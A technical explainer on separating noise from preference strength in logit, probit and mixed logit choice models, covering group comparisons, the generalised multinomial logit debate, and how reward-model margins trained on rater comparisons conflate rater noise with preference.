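where e is standard normal noise and w is a factor missing from the data. Suppose that w is also standard normal and has nothing to do with x or e. The event occurs when y* is above zero. An analyst who observes only x has to treat γw + e as the noise, and its variance is γ² + 1. Dividing by its standard deviation gives

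P(event | x) = Φ(βx/√(1 + γ²))

Probit software therefore reports β/√(1 + γ²) instead of β. If β is 1, the reported coefficient is 0.71 when γ is 1 and 0.45 when γ is 2. Allison gives a version for logit that is a close approximation.

This surprises people who are used to linear regression, where leaving out a variable unrelated to x does not bias the coefficient on x. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, confirmed the effect by simulation. Dropping one of two unrelated variables from a probit made the other's estimated coefficient about 30% too small.

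Now suppose x has the same effect on men and women, but γ is 0.5 for men and 1 for women. The estimates will be 0.89 for men and 0.71 for women, and the gap will not disappear in a larger sample.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between two models of the same people. Adding w to the model raises the coefficient on x from 0.71 to 1, which makes it look as though leaving w out had masked part of x's effect. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2009) warn against this kind of comparison in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* and describe it as widespread in sociology.

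Measuring more of the relevant factors should therefore reduce the problem. Allison reports that men's coefficients were not systematically larger in the models of the biochemists that he, Scott Long and Robert McGinnis published in 1993, which included many more variables. This fits his explanation, although adding variables can also change the coefficients for other reasons.

### The Swait–Louviere test

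Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a general four-step procedure for marketing research in 1993. It compares two groups whose choices depend on the same K coefficients.

1. Fit the model to each group separately and add the two log-likelihoods, L₁ + L₂. These fits use 2K parameters.
2. Fit one model to the pooled data, with a single set of coefficients and a free relative scale, which is the ratio of the two groups' values of 1/σ. This fit uses K + 1 parameters. With ordinary logit software, the analyst can multiply the second group's attributes by a trial value of the ratio, refit, and keep the value that gives the highest log-likelihood, L_r.
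3. Test for equal preferences by comparing 2(L₁ + L₂ − L_r) with a chi-square distribution on 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the test rejects, stop, because the coefficients differ by more than a common factor.
4. Otherwise, fit the pooled model again with the same scale for both groups, which uses K parameters and gives L_p. Test for equal noise by comparing 2(L_r − L_p) with a chi-square distribution on 1 degree of freedom.

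Step 4 assumes equal coefficients, so its result means little unless step 3 has supported that assumption. Allison's comparison has the same structure as step 3. Each sex keeps its own intercept, so the test restricts only the five slopes, and it has 4 degrees of freedom because the restricted model adds a parameter for relative scale.

The two samples can also be two kinds of answer from the same people. In *Discrete choice models: scale heterogeneity and why it matters*, a 2016 working paper, Katrina Davis, Michael Burton and Marit Kragt analyse a survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile. Respondents saw lists of four reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds and picked the most and least important. There were seven reasons in all, so K is 6. The researchers could reject a model with the same coefficients and noise for both kinds of choice (22.82 on 6 degrees of freedom),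 but not one with the same coefficients and different noise (6.39 on 5, p = 0.27). The estimated noise was 2.7 times as large when people picked the least important reason.

The separate fits give conflicting estimates for one of the reasons, which casts doubt on the usual conclusion that people applied the same preferences less consistently when they picked the least important reason. The coefficient for that reason was 0.69 for the "most important" choices and −0.16 for the "least important" ones. The pooled model replaces these with 0.62 and 0.23, both highly significant, which reverses the sign for the "least important" choices. With so few respondents, step 3 could easily miss a real difference.

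Researchers use the same procedure to combine data sets, such as survey answers about hypothetical products and records of real purchases. If the test in step 3 does not reject the hypothesis that the coefficients are equal up to scale, they can estimate one set of coefficients from both sources and use the relative scale to account for the difference in noise.

### What the relative scale assumes

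The data determine the relative scale only if at least one coefficient is the same in both groups, and step 2 assumes that all of them are. If every attribute mattered 40% less for women and the noise were equal, Allison's tests would attribute the difference to extra noise. He acknowledges that they would be unlikely to detect it, whatever the sample size. Step 3 tests only whether the two sets of coefficients are proportional, and attributing the factor of proportionality to noise is a further assumption.

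Other researchers have made the opposite assumption with the same equations. Robert Hauser and Megan Andrew studied how the effect of family background changes from one stage of schooling to the next, and in 2006 they proposed a model in which a set of effects all grow or shrink by the same factor. Williams (2024) ran their program on the biochemist data in a teaching handout, *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*. The estimates were identical to Allison's, including the −0.26, except for the intercepts, which the two programs define differently. Allison would interpret them as showing that women's promotions were 35% noisier than men's, while Hauser and Andrew would conclude that every factor affected women's promotions 26% less. No analysis of these promotions alone could determine which interpretation is correct.

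The assumption can also distort the results when only some coefficients differ. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Williams, 2009) reports a simulation of two groups with the same noise. In the first group, two variables each had a coefficient of 1. In the second group, the first variable's coefficient ranged from 0.5 to 3, while the second variable's was always 2. The test for equal noise in Allison's method wrongly rejected in the vast majority of samples, whatever the first variable's coefficient in the second group.

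Williams also let the second variable's coefficient differ between groups while requiring the first variable's to be equal. The true difference in the second coefficient is 1. This constraint makes the relative scale equal to c, so in a large sample the estimated difference is 2/c − 1. The estimate is correct when c is 1, because the first variable's coefficients are then equal, and Williams's average estimate in that case was 1.06. The estimated difference is 3 when c is 0.5, 0 when c is 2, and negative when c is 3.

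The data on biochemists show how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right. Starting from a pooled logit with equal coefficients and equal noise, an analyst can let either the noise or the coefficient on articles differ between groups. Both versions have eight parameters. The log-likelihood is −836.28 with unequal noise and −835.75 with unequal coefficients on articles, so the second version fits very slightly better. Allison added the difference in noise first, but whichever difference the analyst adds first is significant, and the other one then is not.

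In his handout, Williams also tests a third possibility, that later articles count for less than early ones, by adding the square of the number of articles to the model. This raised the log-likelihood to −823.31, a far larger gain than either of the other changes produced, and reduced the gap between men and women in the coefficient on articles from 0.038 to 0.005. Much of the apparent difference between the sexes may therefore come from fitting a straight line to a relationship that flattens out.

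### Noise as a function of observed variables

Instead of giving each group one noise scale, an analyst can let σ depend on several characteristics of the person or the task:

σ_i = exp(θ · z_i)  and  P_i = F(β · x_i / exp(θ · z_i))

Here x_i contains the variables that affect utility, and z_i contains those that affect noise, which might include age, education or the difficulty of the question. The exponential keeps σ_i positive. z_i has no constant term. A constant would multiply everyone's noise by the same number, so leaving it out fixes the unit. Statisticians call these heterogeneous choice or location-scale models. Allison's model is the special case in which z_i contains only sex.

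Williams recommends the general version, partly because noise rarely depends on one characteristic alone. He adds that it can handle ordered answers as well as yes-or-no outcomes. His example uses the American General Social Survey, which asked in 1977 and 1989 whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her child as a mother who stays at home. Answers were on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When he let the noise depend on year and sex, the model fitted much better (29.3 on 2 degrees of freedom), and the estimated noise was lower in 1989 than in 1977 and lower for men than for women.

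This changed the account of how opinion had moved. In the constant-noise model, strong disagreement fell by 5.0 percentage points and strong agreement rose by 7.4. In the model that let noise vary, strong disagreement fell by 7.9 points and strong agreement rose by little more than 4, so the main change was people abandoning the most hostile position. Researchers can detect a change in spread with four possible answers but not with two, because less noise means fewer answers at both extremes. But this holds only if all respondents draw the lines between the answers in the same places.

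The noise interpretation is less secure with yes-or-no outcomes. Keele and Park draw on Christopher Achen's observation that the formula above also describes a constant-noise model in which utility is β · x_i/exp(θ · z_i). Both descriptions give the same probability for every choice, so a variable in z_i could be making people choose more erratically or making every attribute matter less to them.

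Keele and Park also tested how these models perform when the analyst chooses the wrong variables. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes each. Two variables determined the choice and two others determined the noise. The table gives the average error in the two choice coefficients.

| Model fitted to the data | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probit that ignores the unequal noise | −50% | −50% |
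| Noise model without one of the two noise variables | −66% | −65% |
| Noise model with a proxy for one noise variable (correlation 0.7) | −56% | −56% |
| Noise model with a proxy for one noise variable (correlation 0.9) | −36% | −36% |
| Noise model with a proxy for one choice variable (correlation 0.9) | −61% | −65% |

Only the model with a very good proxy for the noise variable improved on the ordinary probit. Keele and Park conclude that a researcher who mainly wants the choice coefficients may do better to ignore unequal noise than to model it badly. However, part of the error in the first row comes from a difference in units. The true coefficients are measured in units of the noise for a person whose noise variables are both zero, whereas the ordinary probit coefficients are measured in units closer to the typical noise in the whole sample. In the first four rows both coefficients shrink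 by almost the same proportion, so their ratio stays about right. This is because the noise in the simulation was unrelated to the variables that determined the choice. If it had been related to them, the ratio could have been wrong too.

Even when the model included exactly the right variables, the standard errors for yes-or-no outcomes were too small, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82 to 86% of the time. Keele and Park then reanalyzed the study that had made these models popular in political science, in which Michael Alvarez and John Brehm used them to find ambivalence about abortion. The original analysis found 22 significant effects on the noise. With bootstrapped standard errors, which come from refitting the model to resampled data, Keele and Park counted 13, although the entries in their table add up to 14.

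### When the choice of baseline changes the conclusion

An analyst who models the noise still has to pick a baseline group and set its σ to 1. This normalisation cannot affect the fit, but it can change which coefficients look important, as Davis, Burton and Kragt (2019) demonstrate with two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*.

Their 2016 working paper simulates two samples of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. People in sample A care about all four attributes, while people in sample B are indifferent to the first two and have noisier choices. The Swait–Louviere test does not detect the difference in preferences (a chi-square of 0.02 on 3 degrees of freedom), so an analyst who trusts it will fit one set of coefficients with a relative scale. The coefficient on the first attribute is then 0.12 and statistically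 significant if sample A is the baseline, but 0.04 and not significant if sample B is.

The significance changed because the relative scale is itself an estimate. The coefficient for sample B is A's coefficient multiplied by that estimate, so it is subject to the uncertainty in both. Multiplying by a known constant would have shrunk the coefficient and its standard error by the same proportion, leaving the significance unchanged. Davis and her co-authors therefore recommend publishing the rescaled coefficients for every group. They reviewed 15 papers that sorted respondents into more and less consistent classes, and none had discussed how rescaling might change its conclusions.

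Publishing both sets of coefficients is sensible. The pooled model makes the two samples' coefficients proportional, so an attribute that matters to one sample must matter to the other. If a coefficient loses significance in sample B, the test had too little power to detect the attribute's effect, and the result does not show that B is indifferent to it.

The working paper also gives an extreme example with real data, from a survey of 318 people about schemes to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. The researchers separated out 68 respondents who seemed to be answering at random. The test still did not reject the hypothesis that these 68 shared the preferences of the other 250 (8.34 on 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.08). The estimated noise scale for the 68 was over 40 million times as large as for the others, and with that much noise, people with strong preferences give the same answers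 as people with none.

### Choosing now for later

The same ambiguity arises in experiments that compare conditions. In 1990 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson reported that people pick a more varied set of products when they choose several at once for future use than when they choose each one just before using it. Planning ahead may make people value variety more, but greater noise would also produce more variety, because it brings choice probabilities closer together.

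Suppose three snacks have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. In a logit model with σ = 1, a person picks the favourite 67% of the time, and three independent picks include more than one kind of snack 69% of the time. If σ rises to 2, the favourite's share falls to 51%, and the chance of picking more than one kind rises to 83%. The person's utilities are the same in both cases and include no taste for variety.

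Salisbury and Feinberg (2010), in *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research*, argue that delay raises noise instead of changing taste. This is plausible because people know less about what they will want next week than about what they want now.

A taste for variety and greater noise would have different effects when people choose a single snack for next week. Someone who wants variety will avoid repeating a snack but should still pick the favourite when choosing only one, whereas greater noise would reduce the favourite's share in that choice too. It is harder to rule out that delay makes people care less about which snack they get, because halving all the differences in utility would change these choices exactly as doubling σ does.

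### Comparisons that do not require equal noise

Since σ cancels out of the ratio of two coefficients, analysts can compare such ratios between groups even if the groups differ in noise. Among Allison's biochemists, people in more prestigious departments were less likely to win promotion in a given year. Men needed 5.9 articles to offset one point of departmental prestige, and women needed 10.9. But the standard errors are about 1.7 articles for men and 6 for women, assuming the estimates within each group are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

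Health researchers often compare estimates in money terms by dividing each coefficient by the cost coefficient. *Taste or Scale?* (2026), an article in *Medical Decision Making*, combines this approach with the Swait–Louviere test. It uses simulated choices between cancer treatments by 500 patients and 500 caregivers with the same preferences but different levels of noise. The test correctly did not reject equal preferences (a chi-square of 7.87) and strongly rejected equal noise (134.1 on 1 degree of freedom).

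None of the differences in willingness to pay was statistically significant either, and the article describes them as negligible. Yet the estimated gap between patients and caregivers was about 8,000 Canadian dollars for an extra month of life (p = 0.054) and 28,000 for a ten-point rise in the survival rate, when the most expensive treatment on offer cost 20,000. These gaps are estimation errors, because the two groups' true preferences were equal in the simulation. In a real survey, such imprecise estimates would not be evidence that patients and caregivers had the same preferences.

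Predicted probabilities are also safe to compare, since they depend only on β/σ. Scott Long recommends them in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (2009). The analyst lets every coefficient differ between the groups and then checks whether the probabilities differ at values of the variables that matter in practice. Williams's handout applies the method to the biochemists with a simple model that contains only sex and number of articles. Its coefficients imply the following chances of promotion in a given year:

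| Articles | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 8% |
| 10 | 15% | 12% |
| 20 | 34% | 17% |
| 30 | 59% | 25% |

Williams notes that the gap narrows as more variables enter the model but does not disappear. In this model, men and women with 20 articles had different prospects, whether women received less credit for their work or unmeasured factors affected them more. The probabilities may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to stay in the profession, but someone trying to find out whether committees undervalued women's articles would still need to know what caused the difference.

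A marginal effect is the rate at which the probability changes as one variable changes. It also avoids the problem of an omitted variable, as long as that variable is unrelated to those in the model. In the earlier probit with β and γ both equal to 1, an analyst who observes w and averages over its values finds that, at x = 0, the probability rises at a rate of 0.28 per unit of x. An analyst who does not observe w multiplies the smaller coefficient, 0.71, by the height of the normal curve at zero, 0.40, and also gets 0.28.

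Marginal effects also depend on how common the outcome is. In a logit, the marginal effect is the coefficient times p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of the outcome. A coefficient of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points per unit when p is 50%, but about 0.5 points when p is 5%. Two groups with the same coefficients and the same noise can therefore have very different marginal effects because the outcome is rarer in one of them.

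## Estimating how noise differs from person to person

The comparisons so far used the same noise scale for everyone in a group. But many surveys ask each person a series of similar questions, and the answers show that some people in a group respond sharply to every change in price or quality, while others hardly respond to any. Several marketing researchers and economists believed that a model fitted to such data could separate people who choose erratically from people who have unusual tastes. Others replied that no such model can do this, however many questions each person answers.

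The standard tool for these surveys is the mixed logit. It gives person n a separate list of coefficients, θ_n, with one entry per attribute, and treats the lists as random draws from a population. The analyst estimates the distribution of the draws, usually a multivariate normal with mean β and covariance matrix Σ:

θ_n = β + η_n,  η_n ~ N(0, Σ)

The diagonal of Σ shows how much people differ on each attribute. The off-diagonal entries show whether people who respond strongly to one attribute also respond strongly to another, and many analysts set them to zero for convenience. The usual description of the model sets σ to 1 for everyone, so any variation in θ_n looks like variation in taste.

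From 1999 onwards, Jordan Louviere, co-author of the Swait–Louviere test, and various colleagues argued that much of this variation is really variation in noise. Part of their evidence came from surveys that provided enough information to estimate a separate logit for each respondent. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results: the coefficients did not follow a normal distribution, and one person's coefficients often looked like another's multiplied by a constant. If Ana's coefficients on price, speed and comfort are all about half of Ben's, the simplest explanation may be that they have the same tastes and Ana's choices are twice as noisy.

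### The generalised multinomial logit

Fiebig and his co-authors, who included Louviere, turned this idea into two models. The scale-heterogeneity logit gives everyone the same tastes β and lets only the noise differ. If α_n = 1/σ_n is the inverse of person n's noise scale, then

θ_n = α_n β

A less noisy person has a larger α_n, which enlarges all of that person's coefficients in proportion. Since α_n has to be positive, the model gives it a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normal:

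α_n = exp(−τ²/2 + τz_n),  z_n ~ N(0, 1)

The parameter τ measures how much noise differs between people, and if τ is 0, everyone is equally noisy. The term −τ²/2 keeps the average of α_n at 1, which fixes the unit. The paper writes α_n as σ_n, although this quantity is the inverse of the noise scale. With ten attributes, this model uses one parameter to describe all the differences between people, while a mixed logit with a full covariance matrix needs 55.

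The generalised multinomial logit combines the two kinds of variation:

θ_n = α_n β + γη_n + (1 − γ)α_n η_n

As in the mixed logit, η_n is the person's departure from average tastes, and Σ describes how those departures vary. The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much α_n rescales the departures as well as the averages. When γ is 0, the formula becomes α_n(β + η_n), so α_n multiplies every coefficient in full, as a difference in noise would. When γ is 1, it becomes α_nβ + η_n, so α_n multiplies only the averages. Setting τ to 0 gives the mixed logit, setting Σ to 0 gives the scale-heterogeneity logit, and setting both to 0 gives the ordinary logit.

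### Ten surveys

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys of hypothetical choices. The surveys had 79 to 827 respondents, who each answered 4 to 32 questions. The table compares the fits by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a model makes the observed choices more probable and rises with each added parameter. Lower values are better. For models with several versions, the table gives the version with the lowest BIC.

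| Survey | Ordinary logit | Scale-heterogeneity logit | Mixed logit | Generalised logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests, Jewish sample | 7,523 | 5,777 | 5,626 | 5,601 |
| Genetic tests, general sample | 9,390 | 6,601 | 6,535 | 6,487 |
| Mobile phones | 9,074 | 8,121 | 8,190 | 8,197 |
| Pizza delivery A | 3,378 | 3,233 | 2,933 | 2,889 |
| Holidays A | 6,201 | 6,011 | 5,244 | 5,192 |
| Pap smear | 3,104 | 2,189 | 1,984 | 1,979 |
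| Pizza delivery B | 13,641 | 13,372 | 12,081 | 11,693 |
| Holidays B | 27,116 | 26,224 | 23,519 | 23,291 |
| Charge cards A | 6,846 | 5,707 | 5,883 | 5,898 |
| Charge cards B | 8,346 | 7,007 | 7,166 | 7,182 |

The generalised logit ranked first in seven surveys and the scale-heterogeneity logit in three, so a model with unequal noise ranked first in all ten. The margin over the mixed logit ranged from 5 points for Pap smears to 388 for the second pizza survey. The abstract of the 2010 journal version of *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* also reported that a model with unequal noise ranked first in all ten.

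The estimated differences between people were large. In the Jewish sample, whose members chose whether to have tests for Tay–Sachs disease and cystic fibrosis, τ was 0.45. At that value, a person at the 90th percentile of α_n has coefficients 57% above the average, and a person at the 10th percentile has coefficients 46% below it. If α_n measures only noise, the choices of the person at the 10th percentile are nearly three times as noisy as those of the person at the 90th.

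The three wins for the scale-heterogeneity logit are less clear than they look, because the winning versions also let people differ in their baseline liking for each option, which is a difference in taste. For charge cards A, letting the noise vary raised the log-likelihood from −3,354 to −3,217. Letting the baselines vary as well raised it much further, to −2,768, and the estimate of τ fell from 1.86 to 0.40. For mobile phones, by contrast, the noise term alone achieved 71% of the generalised logit's improvement over the ordinary logit.

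The second pizza survey shows why the generalised logit fitted better. Of its 328 respondents, 24 always chose the fresher pizza and 27 always chose the cheaper one, while others seemed almost indifferent to every attribute. A normal distribution cannot easily produce both the extreme and the indifferent respondents. Suppose that one of two identical pizza services switches to all-fresh ingredients and raises its price by 4 dollars. The generalised logit predicts that 8% of customers will almost certainly choose it, 5% will almost certainly not, and 14% will still have a 50% chance of choosing it. The mixed logit predicts that 8% will still have a 50% chance and that almost nobody will be nearly certain either way. The two models nevertheless predict nearly the same total demand, 51% and 52%.

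Fiebig and colleagues also tested their method on 80 simulated data sets, some generated by a mixed logit and some by the generalised logit. In 68 of them, BIC correctly identified whether noise differed from person to person. But the simulated tastes were always normal and the simulated noise always lognormal, as the fitted models assumed. The test therefore doesn't show how well BIC works when everyone is equally noisy and tastes follow some other distribution.

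### Hess and Rose's reply

That possibility is central to Hess and Rose's 2012 reply, *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* They accept that people may well differ in noise but argue that models of this kind cannot measure the difference.

Their argument starts from the familiar fact that logit probabilities depend only on the product θ_n = α_nβ_n, where β_n now stands for person n's own tastes. The probability of a series of choices by a randomly drawn person is therefore

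P = ∫ [ Π_t P(choice t | θ) ] f(θ) dθ

where f is the distribution of θ in the population. Asking more questions does help, because it gives a better estimate of f, and with enough questions an analyst could learn each person's θ_n almost exactly. However, every θ_n is compatible with every positive α_n, as long as the person's tastes are θ_n/α_n.

An analyst could set α_n to 1 for everyone and attribute all the variation to taste, or set it equal to the size of each person's price coefficient. In the second case, money matters equally to everyone, and every difference in price sensitivity becomes a difference in noise. Economists call this a model in willingness-to-pay space and use it because it lets them estimate the money value of each attribute directly. The two arrangements predict the same choices if their distributions match.

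Hess and Rose then explain what unequal noise would look like in a mixed logit. If people differed only in noise, all their coefficients would grow and shrink together, so the coefficients would be perfectly correlated. If tastes differ too, and do so independently of noise, the covariance between two coefficients is

Cov(θ_1, θ_2) = E[α²] Cov(β_1, β_2) + Var(α) E[β_1] E[β_2]

The last term is the contribution of unequal noise. A mixed logit with a full covariance matrix estimates the left-hand side as a single number, so it already allows for unequal noise. A mixed logit that sets the correlations to zero does not allow for it, so it may exaggerate the differences in taste.

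Correlation between tastes can produce the same covariance between coefficients as differences in noise. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give an example about buying energy-efficient appliances. Customers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. Customers who dislike borrowing may want rebates and ignore loans, which lowers the correlation, while unequal noise would raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, a researcher cannot tell from the choices how much each of these three influences contributed.

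Hess and Rose conclude that the generalised logit's better fit shows only that its more flexible distribution of coefficients suits the data. Fiebig and colleagues had compared a normal distribution with the product of a normal and a lognormal. The product can be skewed and has fatter tails, so it can accommodate the pizza customers at both extremes, whether they are there because of noise or taste. Fiebig and colleagues had already conceded much of Hess and Rose's point in a footnote, where they called the two kinds of model "just different ways of specifying the distribution of coefficient heterogeneity".

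### Noise and taste among Danish travellers

To make a fair comparison, Hess and Rose needed a case in which adding a noise term does not change the shape of the distribution. Lognormal distributions provide one, because the product of two lognormals is itself lognormal. Take travellers who choose between routes that differ in time and cost, and let θ_T and θ_C measure how strongly a traveller's choices respond to each. Taking logarithms gives

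ln θ_T = ln α + ln β_T  and  ln θ_C = ln α + ln β_C

Suppose that ln α has variance τ² and is independent of tastes. Let v_T and v_C be the variances of ln β_T and ln β_C, and c their covariance. Then

Var(ln θ_T) = v_T + τ²
Var(ln θ_C) = v_C + τ²
Cov(ln θ_T, ln θ_C) = c + τ²

Choices can determine the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Adding 0.1 to τ² and subtracting 0.1 from each of v_T, v_C and c leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst can get a unique answer by assuming that tastes are uncorrelated (c = 0), but this attributes the whole covariance to noise.

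Hess and Rose fitted a series of models to 17,020 route choices by 2,197 people from a 2004 Danish survey. An ordinary logit had a log-likelihood of −11,379. Letting only the noise vary from person to person raised this to −10,257, a very large gain for one parameter. But this model assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it counts any differences in taste as differences in noise. The estimated value of an hour's travel also fell from 38 kroner to 9.

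Next they let tastes vary, with a correlated normal distribution, which gave a log-likelihood of −9,654. Letting the noise level vary between people as well, with a lognormal distribution, improved this to −9,347. However, the normal distribution describes these travellers' tastes badly. In the model where everyone has the same noise level, its estimated mean and spread imply that about 37% of them prefer longer journeys. The gain of 307 therefore may not mean that some travellers were noisier than others, although earlier studies would have taken it as evidence of that.

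A lognormal distribution of tastes rules that out. With this distribution, a model with equal noise reached −9,327, which is better than the previous model, even though that model had unequal noise and one more parameter. The table shows this model and two others with lognormal tastes.

| Model with lognormal tastes | Log-likelihood | τ² (noise) | v_T (time) | v_C (cost) | c (covariance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
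| Equal noise, correlated tastes | −9,326.7 | 0 | 3.56 | 5.39 | 3.28 |
| Unequal noise, uncorrelated tastes | −9,326.5 | 3.44 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 0 |
| Unequal noise, correlated tastes | −9,323.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 5.62 | 3.44 |

Noise accounts for none of the variance of ln θ_T in the first model and 95% in the second, yet the two fit equally well. The third has one parameter too many, so its split between noise and taste is arbitrary, and the software happened to stop where noise accounts for less than 1%. Adding τ² to the other three columns gives nearly the same total for every model. The models are algebraically equivalent, and the small differences in fit come from the simulation the software uses to approximate the integral.

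Any τ from 0 to about 1.88 fits the totals in the first row equally well. At 1.88, a traveller one standard deviation noisier than the median would have more than six times the median noise.

A fourth model, with equal noise and uncorrelated lognormal tastes, fitted worse than the first by 136 log-likelihood points, so travellers who respond strongly to time do tend to respond strongly to cost as well. Their choices do not show whether this is because they are less noisy or because they care more about both.

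### Later positions

Some researchers thought the pattern of correlations could nevertheless identify noise. Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, points out that when tastes are normal and uncorrelated, unequal noise gives the attributes with the largest average coefficients the most skewed distributions and the strongest correlations. Feit's method uses this pattern to estimate each person's noise relative to the median. It requires noise to be independent of tastes, and Feit notes that it cannot work with a single coefficient.

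In a survey about personal computers, the method estimated higher noise for older respondents and lower noise for self-described experts. Both results are plausible, but Hess and Train object that a noise term linked to age also captures any other age-related variation in the coefficients. Older respondents might, for example, care less about the features of computers. More generally, when a model combines normally distributed tastes with lognormally distributed noise, its noise parameter captures any variation in the coefficients that is closer to lognormal than normal.

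Most users of the generalised logit assume uncorrelated tastes. With ten attributes, the model then has a single parameter, τ, to represent 45 possible correlations, so τ will usually be significant if the coefficients are correlated for any reason. An analyst can test this restriction against a mixed logit that estimates all 45 correlations, provided each coefficient has the same distribution in both models. If the test does not reject the restriction, the correlations are consistent with the pattern that unequal noise alone would produce, but they might have another cause, or the sample might be too small to reveal one.

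Hess and Train also criticise Fiebig and colleagues' advice not to rescale the baseline liking for each option. Greater noise would shrink those baselines along with every other coefficient, so a term that does not rescale them cannot represent noise.

Keane and Wasi, two of the model's four developers, later took a more cautious position in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* (2016). They acknowledge that rescaling all the coefficients is observationally equivalent to rescaling the noise in the opposite direction, and accept that some researchers may prefer to treat the generalised logit as just another flexible distribution. In two of their three case studies, a mixture of several normal distributions, with no noise term, fitted substantially better. Choice Modelling Academy now teaches students, in its slides for *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025), that correlated coefficients allow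 for unequal noise but "cannot disentangle it".

### What the estimates can still tell us

Choice data can refute the claim that people differ only in noise. If that were true, everyone's coefficients would be proportional, and everyone would put the same value on an hour of travel. In the Danish survey, the noise-only model's log-likelihood was about 930 points below those of the best models, which is very strong evidence that tastes differ. Choice data cannot refute the opposite claim, that people differ only in taste, because differences in taste can produce any pattern of coefficients, including proportional ones. Choices alone can neither confirm nor refute Louviere's claim that much of the variation is noise.

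Many uses of these models do not require knowing how noise differs from person to person. In *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010), Greene and Hensher found that allowing for unequal noise as well as varied tastes improved the fit, but that leaving out unequal noise made little difference to estimates of willingness to pay or to predicted responses to price changes. This was one empirical assessment, and they call for more in the abstract. Hess and Rose dispute their interpretation of the noise term, but a forecast needs only the distribution of θ.

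To measure noise itself, Hess and Rose recommend using other information, such as a separate measure of how engaged each respondent was with the survey. They also mention utility functions that are non-linear in the coefficients, so that multiplying all the coefficients by a constant no longer has the same effect as reducing the noise. The noise estimate would then depend on choosing the right function.

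Suppose two travellers both value an hour at 60 kroner, and a faster route saves 20 minutes for an extra 10 kroner. Each gains the equivalent of 10 kroner by taking it. If the first traveller's cost coefficient is 0.3 per krone and the second's is 0.1, a logit model predicts that the first will choose the faster route 95% of the time and the second 73%. All of the second traveller's coefficients are a third of the first's, either because the second traveller is three times as noisy or because they care a third as much about both time and money. If the faster route closed, each would lose the equivalent of 10 kroner, but we can't tell from their choices whether one of them would mind more.

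## Reading a reward model trained on comparisons

A reward model is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores come from a neural network, so the reward margin between two responses estimates the log odds that a rater drawn from the pool will choose one over the other. Those odds depend on how strongly raters prefer one response, how noisily they choose and how much they disagree with one another, so the margin alone doesn't measure how much better people find that response.

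### What the training loss makes a margin mean

Suppose a share p of raters choose response A over response B, and the reward model gives A a margin of m. The average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

−p log F(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − F(m)),  where F(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

Its slope with respect to m is F(m) − p, so the loss is lowest when F(m) = p, which means

m = log[p/(1 − p)]

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) obtain the same result for a pool of raters with different utilities, where p is the average of their choice probabilities. In their model, each rater chooses A with probability F(Δu/τ), where τ is the noise scale, but they set τ to 1 "for simplicity". If all raters share the same Δu and σ, the margin is Δu/σ.

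AI researchers often call the noise scale a temperature. Suppose 90% of raters choose A, which gives a margin of 2.20. If the developer then hurries the raters and their noise doubles, the odds of choosing A fall from 9 to 1 to the square root of that, 3 to 1. Now 75% choose A and the margin is 1.10, even though the raters' opinions of the two responses haven't changed. If the noise doubles on every pair, every margin halves and their relative sizes stay the same. The margins are harder to interpret when the noise differs from one kind of pair to another.

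Suppose 95% of raters prefer a clean answer to the same answer with a typo, and 60% prefer a correct answer to the same answer with a subtle factual error. A logit reward model fits these percentages with reward margins of 2.94 and 0.41, so it penalises the typo about seven times as heavily as the error. Yet raters may care more about the error. If the utility difference is 1 for the typo and 3 for the error, noise scales of 0.34 and 7.4 respectively would produce the same percentages.

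Such a large difference in noise is plausible, because subtle errors are easy to miss. Suppose 90% of raters notice the typo and 20% notice the error. Anyone who notices a flaw rejects that answer, and everyone else picks at random. The choice rates are then 95% and 60%. They would be the same even if raters thought the error was a hundred times as bad as the typo, because they depend only on how many raters notice each flaw.

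Raters never compared an answer containing the typo with one containing the error, but the scores also imply a result for that pair. The answer with the error scores 2.54 higher, so the model predicts that 93% of raters would choose it. Collecting that comparison would only partly correct the prediction. If noticing one flaw is independent of noticing the other, 18% of raters would see both flaws and 2% would see only the error, and both groups would choose the answer with the typo. The 72% who saw only the typo would choose the answer with the error, as would half of the 8% who saw neither flaw, giving it a 76% share. An AI model trained on these scores would learn to avoid typos more than falsehoods.

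### One label per pair

So far we have assumed that each pair of responses has a choice rate, but in many preference datasets each pair has only one label, from one rater who saw it once. The likelihood of that label is F(m), which keeps rising as the margin m grows, so fitting the pair alone would push m to infinity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares this to training a classifier on perfectly separable classes, which leads to extreme and badly calibrated probabilities.

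In practice margins stay finite, partly because developers regularise the model, meaning that they add a penalty for large scores or weights. The penalty then helps to set the scale. Take one pair, one label in favour of A, and a penalty of (λ/2)(r_A² + r_B²) on the two scores. The best margin solves

1/(1 + e^m) = λm/2

which gives 2.1 when λ is 0.1, 3.9 when λ is 0.01 and 5.8 when λ is 0.001. The rater did the same thing in all three cases.

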